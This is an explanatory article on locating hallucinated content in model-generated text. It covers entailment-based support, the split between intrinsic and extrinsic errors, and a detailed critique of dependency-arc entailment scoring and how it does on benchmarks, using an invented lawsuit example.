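# Locating Errors in Generated Text: Which Words and Relations the Source Does Not Support

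## Unsupported text and what it means to locate it

Language models often write from a source in their prompt, such as when they summarise an article, answer a question from retrieved documents, or turn a table into prose. The output can read well and still contain claims that the source does not support. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Ordinary detection determines whether an output contains such an error, while error localisation identifies which words, or which relations between words, lack support.

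An output's *source* is the text that has to support it. The model that writes the output is the *generator*, and the model or procedure that checks the output against the source is the *detector*. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reference text", which may also be a document that someone looks up afterwards to check the output. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) also counts code and the results of software tools as sources, and its prompt for detectors describes the source as "the only trusted evidence". A detector therefore treats the source as correct, even where it is mistaken.

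Suppose the source is one sentence, "The museum sued the architect over the leaking roof", and three generators restate it:

- A: "The architect sued the museum over the leaking roof."
- B: "The museum sued the architect over the leaking roof and won damages."
- C: "The museum took the architect to court over the leaking roof."

A swaps the parties and B adds an outcome. C only changes the wording, so a good detector leaves it alone.

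### Support as entailment

The usual test of support is textual entailment, which PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) introduced as a common benchmark task for language systems. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) say that a text entails a hypothesis if a person with a common understanding of language and common background knowledge can infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. Entailment only has to hold from the source to the output, so the source may contain far more than the output.

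"Most likely" requires less than proof. In one of the 2005 pairs, the text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators accepted the hypothesis, although he could in theory have died of his wounds a year later. They were stricter in 2007, when they judged that a rights group's request for Italy's government to investigate Sony did not entail "Italy's government investigates Sony".

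Text can pass this test without using the source's words. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly refers to three fugitives. The source never states the number, but a reader can count them. C passes for a similar reason, since anyone who knows English knows that taking someone to court means suing them.

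The definition is weak on background knowledge. The 2007 guidelines let annotators assume that a state's prime minister is one of its citizens. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, however, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count "President Obama" as unsupported if the article contains the name and the office without connecting them. It is hard to see a principle that separates these two rulings, and in practice what background knowledge is allowed depends on the annotators' instructions.

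### Why neutral and contradicted text share a class

Entailment datasets usually have three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers read a photo caption and write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Work on generated text mostly combines neutral and contradiction into one label. Cattan and colleagues use the labels "supported" and "not supported". In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) score a sentence one grammatical link at a time, using the labels "entailed" and "non-entailed".

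Neutral and contradicted text can be treated together because the source supports neither. A second reason is that the border between them often depends on something neither text states. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a sinking boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if there are two. Similarly, the source contradicts Output A if both describe the same lawsuit. But parties to a building dispute do sue each other, so the architect may have filed a suit too, and the source does not exclude it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, faced this problem with pairs such as "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge", and settled for two labels.

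An editor repairing an output would want to know whether the source rules a statement out or merely lacks it, and merging the two cases hides this difference. Giampiccolo and colleagues describe a pilot task, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up in 2007, that required systems to make this distinction.

Merging labels does not end disagreement either, because annotators must still distinguish entailed from neutral. A detector that matched such labels perfectly would therefore be suspect. When Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of some 57,000 pairs, all five matched on only 58%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 pairs from MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, that the model Llama 3.1 405B had apparently labeled wrongly. They found some room for interpretation in every pair, and for one pair 31 of 100 human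 annotators chose the same label as the model.

### Faithfulness and truth

An output is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. If the museum did win damages, B is factual but not faithful.

Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary and the summary from a fine-tuned GPT model both include "2016". Maynez and colleagues classify the year as a hallucination even though it is correct. They consider such additions acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, but note that the field has no consensus on this. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that true additions could improve a summary.

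Their human study shows how far the two properties can come apart. Three annotators marked unsupported words in summaries of 500 BBC articles. The journalists' summaries contained such words in 76.9% of cases, about the same as the four models' summaries (73.1% to 79.3%). Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. Of the models' additions, over 90% were wrong. Nearly equal rates of unsupported text thus went with very different rates of falsehood. (These models date from 2020 or earlier, and the percentages are no guide to current ones.)

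A paper's terms don't reliably show what it compares the output with, so readers have to check. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, use "factuality" for agreement with the input, as do Goyal and Durrett in their title.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues also sort errors by where their material comes from. An *intrinsic* error misrepresents material from the source. In the summaries of the Goldsmith article, one system produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", though the article describes Khan only as a likely rival for the post. An *extrinsic* error adds material that the source lacks, as when another system renamed Goldsmith "Nigel". A is intrinsic and B is extrinsic. Extrinsic errors were much more common in the 2020 study. Depending on the model, 63% to 72% of summaries contained at least one, compared with 17% to 20% for intrinsic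 errors.

Some papers define intrinsic errors differently. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) defines them as contradictions of the source and includes swapped names among its examples. Both definitions can cover A, but they classify an output such as "The museum sued the architect over a broken window" differently. The error is extrinsic by origin because the window is new material, but intrinsic by the other definition because the window conflicts with the leaking roof in the source. Counts of "intrinsic errors" from two papers may therefore not be comparable. Sorting by origin is more useful for localisation because it shows whether a detector has to find a wrong relation between words from the source or a word with no basis in the source.

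### From a verdict to a location

The 2007 guidelines require a "no" whenever any part of the hypothesis fails to follow from the text. B therefore gets a "no" even though its first nine words repeat the source exactly, and it would get the same label if every word were invented. Goyal and Durrett object that sentence-level entailment models likewise do not show which part of the output is wrong.

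Locating unsupported words is more useful when they make up a small share of the output. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) puts nine human-annotated test sets into one format. In a set of summaries from older systems, 46.6% of the words are unsupported, so throwing away the whole summary loses little. In the summaries of RAGTruth, a dataset of outputs from newer language models, the figure is 3.0%, or 3.6 words in an average summary of 124, so rejecting the whole summary discards a lot of supported text. Different annotation rules probably explain some of the gap. Cattan and colleagues expect errors to become even more local as generators improve. In a typical case from *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), a summary about the ADA, the US disability law, has "twenty or more employees" where the source has "four to fifteen".

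*SOPO* (2026) formally defines the task as taking a source and an output and returning the set of spans in the output that contradict the source or lack support in it. Each span is a pair [start, end) of character positions, counted from zero, with the end position excluded. If the output has no such spans, the detector returns the empty set. The answer for B is {[56, 67)}, which covers the words "won damages".

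There is no such clear answer for A, because no word in it is wrong by itself. Annotators might reasonably mark the two nouns, the verb or the whole sentence. Cattan and colleagues instead define the task as finding the smallest assertions in the output that the source does not support. This definition fits A better, since "the architect sued" is plainly one of those assertions.

Locating errors also seems to be harder than detecting them. Huang and Lane report that GPT-5-mini with a plain prompt reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.691 for picking out faulty sentences and 0.498 for picking out the faulty words. The best of the five detectors that marked words reached 0.518. Sentence and word scores are not strictly comparable, because a single bad word makes a whole sentence count as faulty. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, well behind the best of late 2026.

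### Why shared words mislead

A cheap way to check an output is to count how many of its words occur in the source. On the museum sentences this gives the worst possible ranking:

| Output | Words found in the source | Share | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (parties swapped) | 9 of 9 | 100% | no |
| B (damages added) | 9 of 12 | 75% | no |
| C (reworded) | 8 of 11 | 73% | yes |

The same weakness appears across many summaries. ROUGE, a long-standing score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. Maynez and colleagues found that its correlation with human judgments of faithfulness was only 0.16 to 0.20, compared with 0.43 for an entailment model's score.

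Entailment models can make the same mistake, though. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, then a leading language model, on MNLI and tested it on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got 0% right. Its training data contained few counterexamples to the rule that a text entails any sentence made of its own words: 2,158 examples fitted the rule and 261 contradicted it. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports a similar failure with "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Accuracy on such pairs was below 40% but rose to 85% once the training data included examples of this kind, so much of the fault lay in the data.

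Shared words can also mislead larger models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several chat models on the pairs where shared words point to the wrong answer. GPT-4 got all of them right. Llama 2 70B got 40.7% right, and only 3.6% when the prompt included three worked examples. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. In the four models it examined, the overall representation of a sentence tracked its syntax but hardly reflected who acted on whom, although some attention heads (components that pass information between words) did capture the roles. The strongest models now handle a sentence like A easily, but it remains a fair test for the many detectors that are small models.

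### The arcs of a sentence

What separates A from its source is grammar, and a dependency parse makes the grammar explicit. The parse links each word to the word it depends on, its *head*, and labels the link with its function, such as subject or object. Each labelled link is a *dependency arc*. One word, normally the main verb, has no head and sits at the top. For A the parse looks like this:

```
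sued
├── subject ──> architect
│               └── determiner ──> The
├── object ───> museum
│               └── determiner ──> the
└── modifier ─> roof
                ├── preposition ─> over
                ├── determiner ──> the
                └── adjective ───> leaking
```

In the parse of the source, "museum" is the subject of "sued" and "architect" is the object. A swaps these two labels but connects the same pairs of words, and its other six arcs match the source exactly. B keeps all the source's arcs and adds a few, including one from "won" to its object "damages". C has a different main verb, "took", so its arcs to "museum" and "architect" have no exact match in the source, even though they express a correct relation. Matching arcs one for one would therefore catch A and B but wrongly reject C, so a detector has to judge whether the source entails the relation behind each arc.

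Besides arcs, a detector can judge single words ("won") or spans, which are continuous stretches of text ("won damages"). It can also judge semantic relations, which link an event to one participant or circumstance, however the grammar expresses the link (for example, the architect as the one who sued). Larger units are claims, which are short sentences extracted from the output ("The museum won damages"), and full sentences as the generator wrote them.

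## Scoring each dependency arc

Goyal and Durrett's detection method, dependency arc entailment, scores individual arcs, the smallest of these units that still express a relation. It parses the output, estimates how likely the source is to support the relation each arc expresses, and averages the estimates into a score for the sentence.

### When an arc counts as entailed

An arc counts as entailed if the source entails the relation it expresses between its head and its dependent. In A, the arc from "sued" to its subject "architect" fails this test, while the arc from "roof" to "leaking" passes. The detector scores each arc independently.

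A source that entails a sentence must also entail every arc in it, so one unsupported arc makes the whole sentence unsupported.

Judging an arc on its own requires knowing which event in the source it refers to. Goyal and Durrett assume that the events and people in the two texts correspond unless there is direct evidence against it. In their example, the source describes a military takeover and the output a military coup, and they judge the arc from "coup" to "military" as if "takeover" and "coup" referred to the same event. The assumption also settles the doubt about A. Nothing in the two texts suggests a second lawsuit, so A describes the museum's lawsuit and gets the parties wrong.

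The method leaves out eight types of arc because they have little to do with meaning: punctuation, determiners, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, passive auxiliaries, copulas ("is" in "is late"), markers such as "that", and links the parser could not classify. Dropping the preposition arcs loses little information because the parser includes the preposition in the modifier's label. For example, the arc from "sued" to "roof" has the label "modifier: over". Four of the eight arcs in A remain.

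Omitting auxiliaries is riskier. If an output had "may sue" where the source has "sued", the arc to "may" would not count, and the error could only affect the score of a neighbouring arc. Goyal and Durrett acknowledge a similar gap for negation and quantities, which the arcs do not mark.

### From an arc to a probability

The detector's encoder is ELECTRA, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters. It takes the source and the output as one sequence and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each word, which reflects the word's context in both texts. For each arc, the detector concatenates the vectors for the head, the dependent and the grammatical label. A linear layer and a softmax turn the resulting 2,304 numbers into the probabilities that the arc is "entailed" or "non-entailed".

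```
r(a)     = [ E(x; h) at the head ; E(x; h) at the dependent ; E(label) ]
p(y | a) = softmax( W · r(a) )
```

Here x is the source, h is the output, a is an arc of the output, E is the encoder, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The vector for the label is the same in every context.

Only the output needs to be parsed. The encoder compares it with the source, so an arc can pass even if the source contains no similar arc, as C requires. Goyal and Durrett (2021) dropped the label vector in a later version of the model, described in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. The word vectors presumably carry much of the same information, because the encoder has read the whole sentence.

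### Mean or minimum

The score of a sentence is the mean of its arcs' probabilities of being entailed, where d(h) is the set of arcs that remain after filtering:

```
F(h, x) = ( 1 / |d(h)| ) · Σ p(entailed | a)    for all arcs a in d(h)
```

The table shows how this could work out for A and B. The scores are invented.

| Output | Arc | Relation | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sued → architect | subject | 0.08 |
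| A | sued → museum | object | 0.12 |
| A | sued → roof | modifier (over) | 0.95 |
| A | roof → leaking | adjective | 0.97 |
| B | sued → museum | subject | 0.98 |
| B | sued → architect | object | 0.97 |
| B | sued → roof | modifier (over) | 0.95 |
| B | roof → leaking | adjective | 0.97 |
| B | sued → and | conjunction | 0.70 |
| B | sued → won | joined verb | 0.15 |
| B | won → museum | subject | 0.12 |
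| B | won → damages | object | 0.06 |

The low scores show where both errors are. In A, the low-scoring arcs connect the verb to the two parties, and in B, they all involve "won".

The means are 0.53 for A and 0.61 for B. B scores higher only because it has more correct arcs to offset the bad ones, and this effect grows with sentence length. For example, a sentence with 19 arcs at 0.97 and one at 0.05 has a mean of 0.92, which is higher than that of a fully supported sentence with four arcs at 0.90 each. Using the minimum would rank the two sentences correctly, at 0.05 and 0.90.

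Using the minimum arc score as the sentence's score also follows from the definition, since one non-entailed arc makes a sentence unsupported. Goyal and Durrett note this in a footnote, but they report that the minimum was very unstable in practice, and they use the mean of the arc scores instead.

This may be because a strict rule rejects a sentence for a single flagged arc, while a mean reduces the effect of one mistake. Their model judges 88.4% of arcs correctly. If its mistakes were independent and equally common on good and bad arcs, it would have a 29% chance (0.884 to the tenth power) of judging every arc correctly in a correct sentence with ten arcs. About seven in ten such sentences would then contain at least one false alarm, and the strict rule would reject them.

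Larger units reduce this problem because there are fewer of them. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores sentences by how strongly their likelihood depends on the source. On RAGTruth, scoring each answer by its lowest sentence score instead of the mean raised the AUC (the chance that a random bad answer gets a worse score than a random good one) from 0.736 to 0.814. The gain appeared with the largest scoring model but was not significant with the smaller ones or on another dataset, RAGBench, so taking the minimum seems to require a good scoring model.

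*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a geometric mean as a compromise, multiplying the scores of an answer's n claims and taking the n-th root, so that low scores have the most influence. If any claim scores zero or less, the whole answer fails. For the invented arc scores, the geometric mean is 0.31 for A and 0.40 for B. The long sentence with one bad arc drops to 0.84, below the correct short sentence at 0.90.

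It is hard to choose between these rules by checking them against human verdicts, because people may not apply the strict rule either. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, each of which has one human verdict per summary. On two benchmarks, the human verdicts correlated better with the mean of the sentence judgments than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. Judging errors distort the minimum more than the mean, which could produce the same pattern, but the models' measured error rates were too low to explain it. On one benchmark, HaluEval, the researchers also reviewed 27 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 24 were unfaithful.

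*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) reports that raters instead cut a summary's score drastically for a single mistake, while automatic scores follow the majority of correct parts. This observation comes from manually inspecting cases where scores and raters disagreed in a dataset of one-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues excluded one-sentence summaries from their main analysis, so raters may be strict within a sentence and lenient across several. But taking the mean also worked best in a smaller test of claims within sentences, which counts against that explanation.

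### Labels without annotators

Training requires arcs with known labels. Goyal and Durrett decided against labeling arcs by hand because annotators would have to understand dependency labels and separate the meaning of one arc from the rest of its sentence. Some arcs also have no clear answer once the context has changed too much.

Goyal and Durrett derived labels from paraphrases. They used ParaNMT-50M, a large collection of English sentence pairs made by machine translation, and treated the second sentence in each pair as a correct, or gold, paraphrase of the first. They also used a paraphrase model to generate ten new versions of each input with beam search, which keeps the most probable candidates and ranks them. They assumed that candidates at the top of the beam are mostly accurate and those at the bottom contain more errors.

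Every arc of a gold paraphrase gets a positive label. For the three candidates at the bottom of the beam, the rule is:

1. If the arc also occurs in the input or the gold paraphrase, it is positive.
2. If it occurs in neither, but does occur in the top candidate, it stays unlabelled and training ignores it.
3. Any other arc is negative.

The top candidate also contributes its positive arcs. In an invented example, the input is the museum sentence, the gold paraphrase is C, and the top candidate is "The museum filed suit against the architect over the leaking roof". A candidate at the bottom reads "The museum filed suit over the architect's leaking roof". Its arc from "roof" to "leaking" is positive because the input contains it. The arcs from "filed" to "museum" and "suit" are new but also occur in the top candidate, so they stay unlabelled. The arc from "roof" to "architect's" occurs nowhere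 else, so it becomes negative, which is correct because in the source the roof is not the architect's.

From 20,000 sentence pairs, this procedure produced 100,000 training examples with 520,000 labelled arcs, about 70% of them positive.

To check the labels, Goyal and Durrett annotated the arcs of 100 sentence pairs by hand. The manual and automatic labels agreed 82% of the time. If the manual labels were also 70% positive, the two sets would agree 58% of the time by chance, so the rule is informative but noisy. It wrongly rejected some synonyms and some cases where a pronoun replaced a name or a name replaced a pronoun. Most of the arcs it wrongly accepted match the input exactly but appear in the wrong context. For example, "The museum denied that it had sued the architect" contains the arc from "sued" to "architect", so the rule would accept that arc in an output that reports the lawsuit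 as fact.

A model trained on paraphrases also learns a narrow form of entailment, because a paraphrase and its original entail each other. A summary often generalises, so the source entails the summary but not the reverse. In Goyal and Durrett's example, a source that names John Howard as Australia's prime minister entails that he is a political representative of Australia. Their data contain few such cases. They consider the narrower notion closer to what a summariser should produce, which is debatable for summaries that compress heavily.

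### Accuracy on single arcs

On held-out arcs with automatic labels, the ELECTRA model was right 88.4% of the time. Calling every arc entailed would give 72.7% accuracy. A lexical rule that accepts an arc only if the input contains the same head, dependent and label reached 74.2%.

The labelling procedure makes the comparison with the lexical rule easy to interpret. Since any arc found in the input is positive by definition, the lexical rule can go wrong only by rejecting arcs that express a correct relation in new words. The model's lead of 14 points thus comes from accepting legitimate rewording while still rejecting most new arcs that are wrong. (How its accuracy varies between swapped roles, invented content and synonyms is a separate matter.)

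However, the 88.4% measures agreement with the labelling rule, whose labels matched people's only 82% of the time. Accuracy against human labels could be lower or higher, depending on whether the model also learned the rule's mistakes.

### Ranking pairs of summaries

The main test of the sentence score used data from *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), for which crowd workers checked the output of summarisation systems. Each of the 373 items has a source sentence from a news article and two summary sentences with the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A detector succeeds if it scores the correct one higher, so guessing would yield 50%.

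The table includes a later ChatGPT result on the same items, from *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023). The numbers of pairs are derived from the percentages.

| Detector | Accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS (compares answers to generated questions) | 72.1% | 269 |
| BERT, sentence-level entailment | 72.3% | 270 |
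| Share of arcs that also occur in the source | 74.8% | 279 |
| RoBERTa, sentence-level entailment | 78.3% | 292 |
| ELECTRA, sentence-level entailment | 82.0% | 306 |
| Arc model | 83.6% | 312 |
| Humans | 83.9% | 313 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 85.2% | 318 |

The arc model got about six more of the 373 pairs right than the best sentence-level model, a lead of 1.6 percentage points, and came within one pair of the human result. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so this lead is weak evidence that the arc model is better. The choice of encoder mattered more, since replacing BERT with ELECTRA among the sentence-level models raised accuracy by almost ten points.

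A footnote in the 2020 paper weakens the case further. Goyal and Durrett measured both models' ranking accuracy at several checkpoints during training, and the sentence model's best checkpoint beat the arc model's best. They did not use that checkpoint because they chose checkpoints by accuracy on each model's own training task, and the sentence model ranked best at a different point. Its ranking accuracy varied widely while its entailment accuracy rose steadily. The arc model was more stable, which helps in practice because someone without labelled summaries can't tell which checkpoint ranks best, but stability doesn't mean its best ranking accuracy is higher.

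Goyal and Durrett built a similar test from paraphrases of 100 inputs, and both models scored 79.0%. They found that the arc model tended to reject any arc that was missing from the input, possibly because the same paraphrase generator had produced both the test sentences and the negative training examples.

### Arc labels against sentence labels

The models compared so far differed in both their units and their training data, so Goyal and Durrett also trained both kinds of model on matched data. With the ParaNMT paraphrases, the arc model ranked 83.6% of the summary pairs correctly and the sentence model 73.9%. With 42,000 examples based on MNLI, the scores were 78.5% and 68.8%. The gaps were larger on the paraphrase test, at 79.0% against 58.0% with the ParaNMT data and 79.0% against 64.0% with the MNLI data.

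A gap of almost ten points on 373 pairs is unlikely to be chance, and it is the paper's best evidence for scoring arcs. But the gap may also reflect differences in the quality of the training labels. ParaNMT has no negative sentence pairs, so Goyal and Durrett labelled whole candidates from the bottom of the beam as negative. Some of those candidates may have been accurate, and the sentence model could partly succeed by learning to recognise machine-written text. Arc labels avoid much of this noise because the correct parts of a bad candidate stay positive.

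The MNLI comparison gave both models the same number of training examples, but the examples differed. The sentence model learned from MNLI's original labels, whereas the arc model learned from machine paraphrases of 10,000 MNLI sentences. The sentence model that scored 82.0% was trained on MNLI without the limit on the number of examples. Training on arc labels therefore seems to work better than training on sentence labels when the dataset is small, but much of the advantage disappears when sentence labels are plentiful.

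### Weak correlations on later benchmarks

Later tests were much less favourable. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) introduced *FRANK*, a benchmark of 2,250 summaries from nine combinations of system and dataset. Annotators judged each sentence, and a summary's human score is the average of these judgments. The benchmark measures how well a detector's scores correlate with the human scores.

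A plain correlation would be misleading, because a detector could get a high correlation just by telling the two datasets' styles apart. Of the summaries in the style of XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 92% contained an error, compared with 43% for CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries stay closer to the article. FRANK therefore uses partial correlations, which subtract the part of each score that can be predicted from the system and dataset, then correlate what is left.

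The arc model's partial Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.16, hardly better than the 0.14 of ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE. *FACTGRAPH* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which compares graphs of meaning instead of arcs, reports 0.17 for the arc model on FRANK's test portion, with 0.27 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.03 on XSum. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in human scores left after the adjustment.

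The rank correlation on XSum is hard to trust, although it looks better at 0.33. In FRANK's results, a baseline that matches subject-relation-object triples has a rank correlation of −0.45 on XSum even though its Pearson correlation is 0.00.

Part of the drop comes from input length. Goyal and Durrett trained the model on inputs of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), source and output together. That is enough for two sentences but not for a news article, so the FRANK evaluation cut off parts of the articles. An output can be fully supported by a paragraph that the model never received. Other entailment models also perform poorly on long sources. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), a model trained on MNLI ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but not summaries of whole documents.

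Ranking two summaries is also easier than judging one alone. Two candidates with the same content share most of their arcs, so many of the model's errors cancel out, and the model only has to score the changed part lower. Judging a single summary requires a threshold that works across different articles and lengths. Luo and colleagues give an example with a source in which people on welfare payments provide half of a rental company's income, and a faulty summary that leaves out "half of". ChatGPT accepted the faulty summary when it was given only that one, but chose the correct summary when it was given both.

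The arc model shows a similar gap on data from the same origin. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) turned annotations from the study by Falke and colleagues into a yes-or-no task on whole documents. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%; the arc model scored 63.4% on this task and 50.8% on XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett's follow-up found the same weakness on XSum, where the arc model reached 53.0% with training data from the bottom of the beam. This version applied the strict rule, which rejects a summary for one bad arc, but the rule is unlikely to be the main cause because a sentence-level model did about as badly (54.2%). Retraining on human labels helped far more.

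The near-human score of 2020 was thus for choosing between two short sentences, given the one relevant source sentence, and is little evidence of how well a detector checks a summary against an article. Neither kind of test measures localisation directly, because both reduce the arc scores to one number. A detector can rank a pair correctly while giving its lowest score to an arc that is not the error. It can also have a poor correlation across articles even if the lowest-scoring arc within each sentence is usually the error.

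## Swapped roles, invented content and synonyms

Whether the lowest-scoring arc is the error depends partly on what the generator changed. Role swaps, invented content and harmless rewordings all produce arcs that the source lacks, so a detector that rejected every new arc would also reject the harmless rewordings. For the museum sentences, the table counts the arcs that also occur in the source with the same head, dependent and label.

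| Output | Arcs scored | Also in the source | New arcs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (parties swapped) | 4 | 2 (50%) | sued → architect (subject), sued → museum (object) |
| B (damages added) | 8 | 4 (50%) | sued → and, sued → won, won → museum, won → damages |
| C (reworded) | 5 | 1 (20%) | took → museum, took → architect, took → court, took → roof |

C is the only supported output and comes last, as it did in the count of shared words.

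The error in A can be detected because arcs have labels. The source also links "sued" to "architect", but with "architect" as the object. To score the subject arc, the detector only has to assess whether the architect sued. A sentence-level model has to produce one score for the whole sentence, and all nine words occur in the source. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested accepted every swap of this kind. Goyal and Durrett show scored outputs in which a wrong subject-object pair is the only mistake. The arc model gives the faulty arcs low scores, while a sentence-level model trained on MNLI gives high scores to text that resembles the source. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that arc scores can locate a swap but not how often they do.

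B should be easier because neither "won" nor "damages" has a counterpart in the source, so nothing supports the arc between them. Plausible inventions can still go undetected. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) examines an entailment model's mistakes on question answering. The model accepted some fluent false answers, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama".

C has the most new arcs relative to its length, because replacing a word changes every arc attached to it, and a verb usually has several. A new arc can be accepted only on its meaning. In Goyal and Durrett's examples, the arc model accepts one synonym but rejects "changes" where the source has "variations". It gives an even lower score to a candidate that wrongly replaces "variations" with "latter". The model therefore ranks the two replacements correctly, but a detector that flags every rejected arc would flag both.

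A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two rewordings of the same phrase. It is less useful for comparing different kinds of change, and Goyal and Durrett warn that the model may not suit that purpose. Suppose it scored each of C's four new arcs at 0.40 and the arc from "roof" to "leaking" at 0.97. C's mean would be 0.51, just below the 0.53 that A got from the invented scores earlier, so the detector would prefer the false sentence. (Taking the minimum would avoid this, because A's lowest arc scored 0.08.)

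### Accepting synonyms and rejecting inventions

Goyal and Durrett observed that their model is better at identifying invented content and changed subjects or objects than at handling synonyms. They give no accuracy by type of change on real outputs. The nearest thing is an experiment with four kinds of constructed data:

- **Word swaps:** They exchanged random words of the same part of speech. Arcs that also occur in the original sentence count as supported, and all others as unsupported.
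- **Automatic labels:** This is the data from machine paraphrases described earlier.
- **Synonyms:** They selected ParaNMT pairs with similar structure and small differences in wording. Every arc counts as supported.
- **Invented content:** They deleted a random stretch of a sentence and used the shortened sentence as the source and the full one as the output. The arcs missing from the shortened sentence count as unsupported. They also paired each sentence with the one that shares the most words with it, and labelled all arcs of that second sentence unsupported.

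The table gives the accuracy of four versions of the arc model on each test set, in per cent.

| Training data | Word swaps | Automatic labels | Synonyms | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 98.5 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 80.0 |
| Automatic labels | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| Automatic labels + synonyms | 90.5 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 73.9 |
| Automatic labels + synonyms + invented content | 92.4 | 87.8 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

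The score on each set is the percentage of arcs the model labels correctly. All arcs in the synonym set are supported and all arcs in the invented-content set are unsupported, so a detector that labeled every arc as supported would score 100 on synonyms and 0 on invented content.

The model trained on word swaps is almost perfect on new word swaps but accepts only 29.6% of the synonym arcs, probably because of how its training data was labelled. An arc in that data is supported exactly when the original sentence contains it, so a model can succeed just by matching arcs. The model scores 71.6% on the automatically labelled arcs, close to the 74.2% of the plain matching rule. Training on automatic labels raises the share of synonym arcs accepted to 82.9%, since the gold paraphrases supply many correct arcs in new words, and adding synonym pairs raises it to 96.0%.

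These results do not show the ordering that Goyal and Durrett describe. With automatic labels alone, the model wrongly rejects 17.1% of the synonym arcs and wrongly accepts 25.2% of the invented ones. Adding synonym data widens the gap, with 4.0% wrongly rejected and 26.1% wrongly accepted. Goyal and Durrett used the version with synonym data in the rest of the paper, so the model that rejected "changes" for "variations" had already trained on synonyms.

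The constructed sets probably make synonyms look too easy and inventions too hard. The synonym test pairs were selected in the same way as the training pairs, so results on them are weak evidence about other kinds of rewording. In the invented-content set, some arcs labelled "unsupported" may be supported. If the most similar sentence to the museum's were "The museum sued the contractor over the leaking roof", its arc from "sued" to "museum" would count as unsupported even though both sentences contain it. Such arcs may be common, because the word-swap model was wrong on 20% of this set. That model seems to work much like arc matching, and pure arc matching can fail here only where the two sentences share an arc. Part of the rise to 97.6% may therefore come from learning how the set was labelled.

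The word-swap set is also an imperfect test of swapped roles, because it mixes supported and unsupported arcs and because random exchanges can produce nonsense such as "The roof sued the architect over the leaking museum", which a language model could reject without consulting the source. The claim that synonyms are harder is therefore based on the researchers' inspection of outputs.

Goyal and Durrett later compared flagged arcs with human labels on real XSum summaries, though without separating the kinds of error. A version trained only on human verdicts on whole sentences found 76.6% of the unsupported arcs, but only 54.9% of the arcs it flagged were unsupported. Training on the words annotators had marked as wrong raised these figures to 78.2% and 69.7%, so the finer labels mainly reduced false alarms. Some of the false alarms were presumably rewordings, because XSum summaries often depart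 from the article's wording.

### The preference for shared arcs

The arc model and the sentence-level model tied at 79.0% in the paraphrase test. Goyal and Durrett noticed in this test that the arc model is biased toward arcs that also occur in the input, which helps explain its trouble with synonyms.

Its training labels encourage this, because an arc that occurs in the input is always labeled positive. On held-out arcs, the matching rule is right 74.2% of the time. It errs only on supported arcs in new words, so these make up the other 25.8%. Unsupported arcs, which are all new, make up 27.3%. The remaining arcs, about 47%, occur in the input and are always positive, while the new arcs are split almost evenly between supported and unsupported.

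If the model accepts every arc that also appears in the input, all its errors fall on new arcs. Its overall accuracy of 88.4% would then mean about 78% accuracy on new arcs, and four of C's five arcs are new.

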